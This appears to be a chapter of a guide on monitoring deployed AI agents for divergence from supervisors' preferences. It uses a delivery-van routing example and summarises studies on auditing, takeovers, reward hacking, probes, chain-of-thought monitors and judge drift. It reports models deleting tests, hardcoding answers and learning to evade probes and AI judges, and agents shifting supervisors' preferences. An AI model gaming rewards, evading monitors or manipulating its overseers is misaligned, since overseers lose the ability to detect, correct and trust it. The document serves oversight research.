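
### Letting earlier results guide the next audit

The tester may not know which types of cases to choose. Zhou and colleagues let an auditor pick the next group of cases after seeing the earlier results. The auditor can't use these cases to estimate the average rate of disagreement, but can still find out whether the agent does badly on some sizeable group of cases.

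The test starts by assuming that no such group exists. In the experiments, a group had to contain at least 5% of all cases, and the agent counted as failing on a group if its accuracy there fell below a chosen level. At each step, the auditor chooses a suspicious group, draws a random case from it and has someone judge the result. The evidence grows after a wrong answer and shrinks after a right one, as in the van example. The most successful version also kept updating its estimate of the failure rate, and spread its stake over many possible starting points so that early audits of healthy groups didn't cancel out a later discovery.

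Zhou and colleagues applied this auditing method to a language model that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as housing, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, with agreement ranging from 58% to 100% across categories. With the required accuracy set at 83%, the auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without knowing which category each case belonged to. In a separate test with artificial faults, an auditor that already knew where the fault was could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 cases, while auditors that had to find the fault themselves needed more.

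A second e-process tests whether the agent has passed. This test can begin only after a minimum number of audits, which the auditor commits to in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no such test can correctly declare a pass more often than it would wrongly declare one. Even after that point, a pass covers only what this auditor searched. In the experiments with artificial faults, audits that followed a fixed plan often passed a faulty model because they checked the wrong places. An office that audits this way should therefore keep its random stream running, so that it also checks trips the auditor did not suspect.

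## Warning signs that appear before anyone is asked

Audits take people's time, so a dispatch office can check only a few of its agent's decisions each day. Ordinary work also leaves records that take almost no extra effort to collect, such as when dispatchers interrupt the agent or undo its actions, and how its performance figures change. If the agent runs on a language model, developers may also be able to examine the model's internal activity and the reasoning it writes. Any of these records may point to a divergence before an audit finds one, but they all change for harmless reasons too.

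### Takeovers, rejected plans and undone work

A takeover happens when a supervisor interrupts the agent and acts in its place. Software can log the time, what the agent was doing and what the person did instead. People also object to an agent's work without taking over. For coding agents, *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) distinguishes between correcting the agent, rejecting or reverting its work, interrupting it, and redirecting it to another approach. In one real session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked for an edit to a README file, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

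Objecting takes effort, so an objection should be more informative than a click on "accept", which Anthropic suggests can become a habit. Objections can also help distinguish agents whose finished work looks the same. *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents with simulated users, counts corrections separately from task success because two agents may produce similar code after very different amounts of steering.

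Many objections are never logged. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions but counted only problems that the developer raised in the conversation, so it would miss a developer who quietly discards or rewrites the agent's code. A dispatch office can detect some of these unspoken corrections by comparing the route the agent proposed with the one the van drove.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied what leads people to take over. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers separately trained reference agents and used their value functions to estimate how good each situation and action was.

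If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions should have scored worse at takeovers than at other times. They scored about the same. What differed was the robot's progress over the preceding steps:

progress = V(situation now) − V(situation k steps ago)

V, the estimated value of a situation, rises as the robot gets closer to finishing. People tended to take over after V had levelled off or fallen. The instructions may explain part of this result, because participants were there to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

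Stalled progress is still a weak predictor. On held-out data, a rule that predicted a human takeover whenever progress fell below a threshold caught 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were takeovers. A rule based on single bad actions caught 45%, and 11% of the moments it flagged were takeovers. Random guesses, made as often as people took over, scored about 8% on both measures.

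The corrections were often poor. During 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal. The person's action scored better than the robot's at the same moment in 51.8–69.9% of corrections, and the fully trained robot's choices generally scored better than the person's. Sometimes the person and the robot were solving the task differently, for example by gripping an object from opposite sides.

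A takeover therefore shows that somebody disliked a stretch of behaviour, but it does not prove that the person's action was better. If a tester treats each takeover as a pairwise comparison that the human's action won, and this is right 60% of the time, each comparison gives about 0.03 bits of information, compared with 0.28 bits if it is right 80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues' training method uses corrections as hints about what to try and the task's reward to determine what worked. It outperformed methods that imitated the corrections, although imitation was competitive when simulated experts made perfect corrections.

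These scores measure only how quickly the robot reaches its goal. A dispatcher who replaces Q with P makes the trip six minutes longer, so a good correction would score as a mistake on this kind of measure. Corrections may be better than the study suggests when people care about more than speed.

The link between takeovers and stalled progress is a more serious problem for detecting divergence. A van on route Q makes excellent progress while it passes the school, so nobody may think to step in. People are more likely to take over a van stuck in traffic on route P, even though P is the route the dispatcher wants.

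Takeover rates also depend on who is supervising. Anthropic research covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom. Takeovers could fall because the agent has improved, because the dispatcher trusts it more, or because the dispatcher has stopped watching. The office should count takeovers per hour of actual supervision and keep each dispatcher's figures separate.

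### A proxy that rises while another measure falls

One warning sign is a proxy that keeps improving while an independent measure of what the supervisor wants gets worse. Most offices already track a proxy, such as average travel time. If the van takes Q instead of P, its travel time falls by six minutes, but its cost to the dispatcher rises by four. A tester who sees only travel times will conclude that the agent has improved.

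*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern evidence for this pattern to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who showed in 2023 that training against a learned reward model first raises true quality and then lowers it. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when an AI judge scores answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. They trained a language model on medical questions, using a cheap judge's scores as the reward. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

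Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The two judges disagreed from the start, so the size of the gap between their scores proves little. A judge that always scores 20 points too high shifts its whole curve up, but that constant error can't make one curve rise while the other falls. The stronger judge's errors could still explain the divergence if they changed as the model's writing changed. Yang and colleagues examined which criteria the weaker judge wrongly marked as satisfied and how the answers had changed, and found signs of template-like shortcuts. They had no human measure of quality throughout training, so the evidence for a real decline is good but indirect.

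In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known faults to a judge to find out how early such a split can be detected. One version gave extra reward for answers that contained self-praise. The researchers tracked the score with and without the extra reward to date when the model began exploiting it. In the six runs where this happened, the exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded habit was already common in good answers.

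An AI agent then searched the training logs for the step where exploitation began, without seeing the separate scores. It compared early and late answers, suggested what the shortcut might be, measured how common it was and narrowed down when it started. The best version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that judged the answers at each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

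Both studies observed the split during training, when every update pushed the model towards a higher proxy score. An agent that no longer learns isn't under that pressure. In deployment, the company can look for the split by charting the proxy score and the audit results across successive versions of the agent. The split can appear if the company retrains the agent on delivery times, keeps whichever version scores best or lets the agent store lessons from past trips.

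Suppose on-time deliveries rise from 91% to 95% over three months while audited approval falls from 96% to 91%. With 100 random audits in the first month and 100 in the last, the standard error of the 5-point fall is about 3.5 percentage points, so chance could explain it. With 500 in each month, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The office should also check whether the mix of trips has changed or the auditors have become stricter. If it checks the figures repeatedly, it should use a formal alarm such as an e-process.

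A second AI judge is a poor substitute for the audits, because it may share the first one's weaknesses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a model that learned to get past one judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three other judges, which played no part in its training, by 30–34%.

### Activity inside the model

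A language model computes thousands of numbers for each word or word fragment it writes. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is doing something specific, such as cheating on a test. It can raise an alarm before the model finishes, and it doesn't need an explanation from the model. Building a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its agent usually doesn't have.

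In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect programming shortcuts, such as deleting a failing test or writing the expected answer directly into the code. They collected 173,561 runs from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and an AI judge labelled most of them. The best detector that needed no extra pass through the model combined several probes with simple features of the finished files. It caught 99% of the shortcuts while wrongly flagging 1% of the other runs, and added about eight milliseconds. Probes used after asking the model whether it had responded truthfully caught 91–93% at the same false-alarm rate.

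The choice of training labels made a large difference. An agent may delete one test and still fail another, so its shortcut earns no reward. When the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating ranked an attempted shortcut above an honest run 13–65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on all attempts did so at least 96% of the time. A probe for a delivery agent should similarly be trained on every school road the dispatcher would reject, whether or not a parent complained.

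About 20% of the test runs contained shortcuts, because the researchers' prompts permitted them. Under a neutral prompt, 0.9% did. The table applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to 10,000 runs with different shares of shortcuts.

| Runs with a shortcut | Shortcuts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,980 | 80 | 96% |
| 0.9% | 89 | 99 | 47% |
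| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Even in the middle row, the alarms are useful for choosing which runs to examine. A person who examined all 188 flagged runs would find 89 shortcuts, compared with about two in 188 runs chosen at random. But more than half of the flagged runs would be honest, so automatically stopping every flagged run would often interrupt good work.

The calculation also assumes that the detector works as well on the new runs, and Jiang and colleagues' transfer tests gave mixed results. Their detectors worked well with prompts that didn't permit shortcuts. When the training data left out one family of shortcuts, detectors still ranked unfamiliar tricks in the solution correctly 99% of the time, but the figure was only 76–82% for tampering with tests. On a different set of programming problems, one type of probe scored 92%, but the type the researchers had selected because it did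 best on their own training data scored 63%.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested whether a detector still works after the model is updated. They took a version of GPT-OSS-20B that effectively never cheated and recorded its internal activity as it read examples of cheating and honest reasoning written by a different model. They built a detector from these recordings, then applied it unchanged to a later version that reinforcement learning had taught to cheat. Among 553 responses, the detector caught every one labelled as cheating and wrongly flagged 14 others. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit that didn't appear in the final answer.

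This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a warning in place before a fault appears. But the researchers knew which exploits to expect and wrote examples of them, so it doesn't show that a detector would notice a kind of cheating nobody had imagined.

On longer tasks, a tester has to decide how to combine thousands of readings. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied 103 coding runs of up to 120 turns, 42 of which ended in successful cheating. A simple probe's readings were especially volatile shortly before the model cheated or stated that it would. Meek and colleagues therefore suspect that the highest reading in a stretch gives better warning than the average, which could hide a brief spike. However, if the highest reading is used, a long honest run has more chances to trigger an alarm, so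 a tester should set the threshold using honest runs of similar length.

A probe can detect only what its labels describe, and none of these studies labelled divergence from a supervisor's preferences. An agent with a w of 4 drives Q because it ranks Q highest, which isn't cheating, so there is no obvious reason why a probe for cheating would react. To detect this fault, the developers would need examples of routes that the dispatcher had carefully considered and rejected. For the simple routing agent, a probe would be pointless because the score log already shows w.

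### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. A second model can read this text and flag passages where the agent plans something its supervisor would reject. For example, the agent might write that Q passes a school but the dispatcher's screen won't show it. The route and travel time would reveal this less clearly.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations of three kinds to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. Some changed one thing in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell from the reasoning that this had affected the answer. Others used problems with only a few possible solutions and checked whether the monitor could identify the steps the model had taken. The rest checked whether the monitor could predict a known property of the result,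 such as cheating. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

OpenAI found very low monitorability on a task designed to reveal whether a model's reasoning showed sycophancy. An agent that has learned to say what pleases its supervisor may therefore write little about doing so in its reasoning. OpenAI also cautions that its tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests.

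Asking the model follow-up questions about its behaviour gave the monitor more information. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote while answering rather than from the answers. This fits the evidence that a model's direct statements about its preferences are unreliable.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can miss bad actions and flag good ones. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated attacks, the models' reasoning often left out the harm to real people. An agent may also consider a shortcut and reject it, as when it considers Q, remembers the dispatcher's rule and drives P. Meek and colleagues had to review their AI judge's labels a second time because some passages it had marked as cheating only discussed the idea. The monitor should therefore look for a commitment to act and compare it with what the agent then did.

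Current models seem to have difficulty deliberately disguising their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an OpenAI study in which reasoning models almost always failed to deliberately manipulate their written reasoning. But training can change what a model writes without any intention to disguise it.

### When a warning signal becomes a training target

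A developer with a good detector will be tempted to train the agent to trigger it less often. The agent can lower its alarm rate by behaving better, or by behaving badly in ways the detector misses. If the agent is penalized for taking roads past schools marked on a map, it may learn to avoid schools or to prefer roads past schools that the map omits.

Wong and colleagues tested this with a small model whose programming environment let it overwrite the function that ran its tests. They penalised the model whenever a probe or an AI judge detected cheating, but in most runs it still ended up cheating. Models trained against a probe first adopted kinds of cheating that the probe already missed, and later their internal activity shifted so that it registered less on the probe. With an AI judge, 29% of cheating answers included an explanation after the code and 21% printed labelled test results,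 compared with 5% for each without the judge. Both habits made the judge more likely to miss the cheating.

A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work as a penalty. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These matched or outperformed real detectors that had been at least as accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a consistent mistake, such as a judge's tendency to approve well-explained code, but not random ones.

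Other studies had much more success. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to maximise this reward:

reward = R − λ × (detector's score)

R is 1 if the answer passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and the detector's score runs from 0 to 1. With a λ of 0.5, a shortcut that passes still earns at least 0.5, more than an honest failure. After 120 steps, 81% of the passing answers were shortcuts, about the same as with no penalty. With a λ of 10, a shortcut that the detector scores at 1 earns −9. With a λ of 2 or 10, the share of shortcuts dropped to 1–5%, and the detector remained accurate.

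In the same environment, Jiang and colleagues penalised the model using a detector based only on the words in its code. The model learned to evade it by writing shortcuts with few comments. By step 240, that detector gave low scores to 339 of 344 shortcuts, and 46% of passing answers in training were shortcuts again. A detector based on the model's internal activity, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

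The way the penalty is applied also matters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared two methods over 720 training steps. Reward shaping lowered the reward when the detector flagged part of an answer. Cheating stayed near zero in all three runs, and the detector still recognised nearly all of a stored set of cheating responses. The other method added the detector's score directly to the quantity that training minimised, so training could work backwards through the detector to find which internal numbers to change to lower that score. By step 720, the detector no longer flagged known examples of cheating.

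Reward shaping isn't always safe, since Wong and colleagues' ordinary reward penalties also shifted internal activity. The quality of the detectors probably explains some of the disagreement. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, like Jiang's group, built theirs for the task at hand, while Wong and colleagues' main probes were trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues built a probe from the model's own earlier cheating, it suppressed the behaviour. But when they repeated the training with the problems in a different order, the model's internal activity shifted about as much as it had with the weaker probe. All these experiments used fairly small models and at most 800 training steps, so they can't show what much longer training would do.

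Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which removes flagged answers from training without penalising them. Screening with probes prevented the shift in internal activity, but models still found kinds of cheating that the probes missed. Screening with AI judges brought no benefit. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but increased the pressure to evade detection, and in the harshest arrangement 40% of runs produced a model whose answers were almost all wrong.

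The same concern applies to written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out effects that are difficult to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less informative, and its policy is to avoid such grading.

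Takeovers could also become a less useful warning sign if the agent is trained to avoid them. An agent that loses reward whenever a dispatcher steps in might learn to choose better routes, or it might learn to keep moving so that it never appears stuck. Repeatedly releasing whichever version sets off the fewest alarms creates a milder form of the same pressure.

A company that trains on a detector should keep a second detector, of a different kind, that it doesn't use for training or for choosing between versions of the model. After each update, it can run stored examples of bad behaviour through the new model to check that both detectors still respond. This won't reveal new kinds of evasion, so the company still needs to audit random samples of the new model's own work. Fewer alarms from the detector used in training are not evidence of improvement unless those audits also show improvement.

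### A closer look, an audit or a halt

The right response to an alarm depends on how often such alarms are correct and how disruptive the response is. If one alarm in a hundred is correct, halting the agent is worthwhile only when a correct alarm would prevent more than a hundred times the harm that a halt causes. A two-minute look at the record needs much less justification. The table ranks the signals by the response they can support, from weakest to strongest.

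| Signal | After one occurrence | After a sustained rise |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover or undone work | Look at the stretch before it | Audit similar trips |
| Probe alarm | Look at the whole run | Audit runs with and without alarms |
| Reasoning that commits to a forbidden action | Hold that action until a person checks it | Audit, and halt the agent if its actions match |
| Proxy improves while audited approval falls | Look for a change in the trips or auditors | Stop retraining and return to an earlier version |

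When a person takes over from the agent, that is weak evidence of divergence, because takeovers happen for many reasons and the person's correction may be no better than the agent's action. An alarm from a probe on the agent's internal activations is more specific, but its reliability depends on how common the behaviour is and whether the probe has worked in that setting. The agent's written reasoning can justify pausing a single action, because it may state what the agent is about to do, and a person can check that quickly.

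Disagreement between the proxy and the audits ranks highest among the warning signs because the audits are already careful human judgements. But it justifies a halt only when there are enough random audits to rule out chance. If the independent measure is another AI judge rather than human audits, disagreement justifies only an audit.

Severity can override this order. One probe alarm may be enough to pause an agent that is about to delete a customer database, because the pause takes minutes and the deletion may be permanent. For a van about to take Q, the same alarm justifies only a note for the next audit.

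Alarms can help decide which trips to audit, but they can't replace random audits of trips that set off no alarm. An agent with a w of 4 could drive Q every day without a takeover, a probe alarm or a suspicious sentence in its reasoning, and its travel times would look excellent.

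## Finding out what changed

An alarm shows that agreement has fallen, but not why. Suppose dispatchers approved 96% of audited trips in March and only 88% in June. An update may have lowered the agent's w, the dispatchers may have become stricter, or a new housing estate may have sent the vans down roads that nobody had asked about. If an AI judge supplies some of the scores, the judge may have changed. Each cause needs a different repair, and the wrong one can do harm. If the dispatchers have changed their minds, restoring an older version of the agent won't help, and the office will lose every improvement made since that version.

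### Asking the same questions again

The quickest way to narrow down the cause is to give stored cases to the agent, the supervisor and any automated judge again, and see whose answers have changed. The tester needs their original answers for comparison, but none of them should see those answers before the retest.

| Whose answers moved | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | An update, new memories, or new maps or tools | Put back one old component at a time |
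| The supervisor's | A considered revision, slips, a new person or the agent's influence | Repeat the questions and ask for reasons |
| The judge's | A new model version or scoring prompt | Set its recent scores aside and have people audit the same trips |
| Nobody's | New kinds of case, a missing feature or a false alarm | Compare the rejected trips with the stored cases |
| More than one party's | A shared cause, such as a new company policy, or a coincidence | Check the judge first, since its scores may have set off the alarm |

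Some answers will change by chance. If a dispatcher normally changes 10% of answers, we should expect about four changes in 40 stored cases, and eight or more only about 4% of the time. The direction of the changes also helps distinguish chance from a lower w. Suppose the dispatcher originally chose the school road in half of the cases and avoided it in the other half. Random changes would tend to go both ways, but a lower w would move answers only towards the school road. Eight random changes would all go the same way less than 1% of the time.

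The stored cases should cover a range of trade-offs so that the changed answers can show how much w has changed. If the dispatcher used to refuse every school road that saved less than ten minutes and now refuses only those that save less than five, w has fallen from about 10 to about 5.

Since a new map alone can change the agent's answers, the tester should run the stored cases with the original map and traffic data, then with the current ones. If the new software chooses the old routes with the old map, the new map caused the change.

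If nobody's answers have changed, the cause is probably something the stored cases don't capture. Suppose a fifth of June's trips served the new estate, and the dispatchers approved 56% of those and 96% of the rest. The estate then accounts for the whole fall to 88%, and the office needs the dispatchers' judgements of the estate's roads. If the rejected trips match the stored ones in every feature the agent uses, it is more likely that the agent is missing a feature.

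### When the judge may have changed

A company that relies on an AI judge can't tell from falling scores alone whether the agent has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* describes how to separate the two using anchor cases, which are stored cases that people have already scored.

Before monitoring starts, the tester sets the anchor cases aside and has the judge score all of them. The baseline is the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores. Suppose the judge scores trips 0.05 higher than the dispatchers do on a scale from 0 to 1.

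While the agent works, the main monitor watches for falling scores on live cases. At regular intervals, the software also draws one anchor case at random and has the current judge score it again. It converts the gap to a number between 0 and 1:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A second e-process then tests whether the judge has become harsher. It multiplies its evidence by:

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

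Here g₀ is the baseline on the same scale, 0.525 in the example, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. If an update makes the judge score trips 0.10 lower than the dispatchers do, g averages 0.45 and, with a λ of 1, the multiplier averages 1.075. If the judge is unchanged, the multiplier averages exactly 1. A second process, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

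The agent can't set off the anchor alarm, because the anchor cases contain none of its new work. But a stricter judge also lowers the live scores, so it can set off the main alarm before the anchor alarm. The decision rule therefore includes a waiting period of W live cases. If the anchor alarm goes off before any main alarm, or within W cases after one, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the main alarm goes off and W more cases pass without an anchor alarm, the verdict is that the agent changed.

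The experiments used streams of 1,200 chatbot answers or summaries, with any change starting at item 300. After every five live items, the judge rescored one of 200 anchor cases. The table also includes a rolling z-test, a common method that repeats an ordinary significance test on the latest anchor scores each time a new score is added.

| Test | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Silent judge update correctly identified | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
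| Stricter scoring prompt correctly identified, with W at 300 | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, anchor method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The silent update replaced one Gemini model with another that was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on any criterion. The main monitor looked only for falling scores, so a more lenient judge was unlikely to trigger it. Those runs show that the anchors can detect a small change, but barely test whether the method correctly identifies the source of a change. Detection was also slow, typically taking about 500 items. With only 50 anchors, rescored once every 20 items, the method found the update in 4 of 60 runs.

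The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered most of the scores. With W at 50 instead of 300, the method attributed the change to the judge in only 91 of the 120 runs on chatbot answers. A longer wait prevents more mistakes but delays any verdict against the agent. A fleet that makes 50 trips a day takes six days to make 300, so a dangerous fault would justify restricting the agent before the verdict arrives.

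In half of the 120 runs, the system had also become worse. When both alarms go off close together, the rule still attributes the change to the judge, and the experiment counted that as correct. *Who Drifted* explains that a changed judge makes the main alarm untrustworthy. Attributing the change to the judge therefore doesn't rule out that the agent has become worse too. The office still needs people to audit recent trips, or a rechecked judge to rescore them.

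The method assumes that the human scores are still right. If the dispatcher's w has fallen since the anchors were scored, an unchanged judge would give wrong scores without setting off an alarm, and a correctly updated judge would look faulty. *Who Drifted* recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The method also pools anchors from all topics, so it is weak at detecting a judge that has changed on only one topic, such as routes past schools.

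Fresh human scores fill some of these gaps. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges that Netflix used to check short explanations of why it recommended a title. During the tests, people rated about 300 new explanations a week. When the judges' agreement with people fell too far, the system started retuning the judges' written criteria, and a person had to review the result.

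Kong and colleagues also suggest a shortcut, which is to track the share of first drafts that pass their judge. The judge returns a rejected explanation, with the reason, to the model that wrote it, and the model can try again up to three times. They treat a lasting fall in the first-draft pass rate as a sign that the writing model has become worse, rather than the judge. The evidence is that weak models kept failing even after many retries. But a stricter judge would also reject more first drafts, so the human ratings are a safer guide.

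### When no set of weights explains the answers

Suppose the dispatcher starts replacing P with R, which takes eight minutes longer. Perhaps P is unlit and the dispatcher has begun to worry about drivers' safety after dark. As with the narrow street, no value of w can explain the choice. A program that can only adjust w will either leave w unchanged despite these corrections or distort it trying to fit them.

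Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot estimate how well any objective available to it could explain what a person did. Their method uses the Boltzmann model of choice:

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β C_θ(x)) / Σ exp(−β C_θ(x′))

C_θ(x) is the cost of option x under the weights θ, and the sum covers every option x′ the person could have chosen. β measures how closely the person's choices follow that cost. When β is 0, the choices are random, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the lowest-cost option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula from earlier sections, with β equal to 1/s.

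Many methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule to estimate β and θ together, and called β the robot's situational confidence. If the most probable β is low for every possible θ, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. The weights need a fixed overall size, because doubling them all and halving β gives the same probabilities. For the van, fixing the cost of a minute at 1 is enough.

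Suppose the dispatcher chooses R over P five times in two weeks. If β is 1/4, the value used so far, each choice has a 12% chance, and the chance of all five is about one in 40,000. If β is 0, meaning the dispatcher chooses at random, the chance is one in 32. The best estimate of β is therefore 0, whatever the value of w. But the same dispatcher consistently prefers P to Q, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

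Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided it as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's objectives could include moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the method inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right objective with high confidence from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
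| Avoid the person's body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| Avoid the person's body, from another starting position | No | High confidence in avoiding the laptop from some demonstrations, low confidence from others |
| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right objective from all 12 |

The last two rows show how the method can fail. From the new starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong objective. Similarly, if most of the unlit roads in a district also pass schools, the dispatcher's dislike of dark roads will look like a high w. In the last row, the robot had the right feature, but its formula favoured lowering the cup immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, so their natural movements looked like mistakes.

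A similar method works for corrections. When a person pushes the arm, the software compares the force of the push with the smallest force that would have changed the known features in the same way. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup is an inefficient way to lower it, so the person probably wanted something else. With another 12 people, estimated confidence was significantly higher for corrections to known features than for corrections to features the robot lacked.

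In a final study, 12 people corrected two versions of the robot. The ordinary version learned from every push, while the cautious version learned little from pushes it couldn't explain. When people tried to keep the cup upright and the robot had no feature for the cup's angle, the ordinary version wrongly adjusted how close it kept the cup to the table. The cautious version ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour in tasks with a missing feature, and the two performed about equally when no feature was missing. Participants also reported less unwanted learning from the cautious version. However, it couldn't learn to keep the cup upright, because estimating confidence can show that a feature is missing but not which one.

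Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation is that a missing feature can look like slight noise. If only two of the dispatcher's last hundred answers involve an unlit street, β barely falls. The problem gets worse with more flexible models, since some combination of their features may fit almost any single answer. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people make mistakes. Bobu and colleagues recommend more varied data, because a single wrong objective is less likely to fit all of it.

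A dispatch office can also repeat the questions that got odd answers. A slip usually disappears when the tester asks again later, but a dispatcher whose preference is based on a missing feature will tend to give the same answer. The tester should then ask the dispatcher what is wrong with P. If the answer is poor lighting, the tester should check it with pairs of routes that differ only in lighting.

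### When the supervisor's answers have moved

If the dispatcher's answers have changed, the tester has to find out whether they reflect a new preference. It helps to repeat the same cases both within and between sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did with choices between kidney patients. If the dispatcher contradicts earlier answers as often within an hour as over a month, the answers are noisy. If the answers are consistent on each day but differ between March and June, the dispatcher's preference has probably changed.

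Even a steady change in someone's choices may not reflect careful thought. Over the sessions, some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. An agent should follow their earlier answers if they were tired, but their later ones if they had worked out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and also need people's reasons. If a dispatcher's reason is "the school moved its entrance to another street," the office can check it.

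A change is easier to identify when it comes from a new person in the job. The tester can give the old cases to both dispatchers, or compare the new dispatcher's answers with the old one's record. If the dispatchers disagree, neither has changed their mind, and the company has to choose between them.

The agent may also have changed the supervisor. Suppose the van drives Q every day, and the dispatcher gets used to 24-minute trips. P now seems slow, and the dispatcher's w drifts from 10 to 5. This influence may never set off an alarm, because it reduces disagreement by bringing the supervisor's ranking closer to the agent's. The office will notice the change only if it repeats the stored questions on a schedule, even when everything seems fine.

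*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the agent and how they would have developed if the agent had done nothing. Nobody can observe both for the same dispatcher, but a company with many depots can approximate the comparison by introducing the agent at randomly chosen depots. If the average w falls from 10 to 5 at depots with the agent and from 10 to 8 at the others, the agent accounts for about three minutes of the five-minute drop. A handful of depots would give only a rough estimate.

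Both groups should answer the same questions at the same times, because the questions may affect people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering, and argues that asking about a preference is itself an intervention. A dispatcher who is asked about schools every month may start to care more about them.

Satisfaction ratings are a poor test for influence. In the experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI adviser that used people's context to personalise its help changed their decisions, but the researchers detected no change in how people rated it. A dispatcher could likewise choose different routes while reporting the same trust in the agent as before.

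People use tutors and therapists to change, so influence isn't always bad. Carroll and colleagues show how hard it is to write a rule that separates good influence from bad. In one of their examples, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at 100. By the third, the total is positive, so an agent that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him, and he will then approve of what it did.

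They compare eight rules for which of a person's changing preferences an agent should serve, and find faults in all of them. Serving the original preferences can prevent a person from legitimately changing their mind, while serving the final ones leaves the agent free to change them. One cautious rule allows an agent to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no agent. In Bob's case, no action meets this condition.

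Kanwal and Tran propose judging influence by its effects on people over time, including whether they endorse their new values on reflection and whether the process protects them from manipulation. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test these criteria. Bob's example shows that endorsement isn't enough, because the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. It is better to ask for the dispatcher's reasons and show the same cases to someone who has never worked with the agent. If the dispatcher can point to new facts about the roads, the change deserves more weight than if they can say only that Q now feels normal.

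### Matching the repair to the cause

If the agent changed for the worse, the office can restore the version that last agreed with the dispatchers. The office should first run that version on current cases, because it may use an old map and send vans over a bridge that has since closed. If the judge changed, the office should restore or retune it, then rescore the trips it judged after the change.

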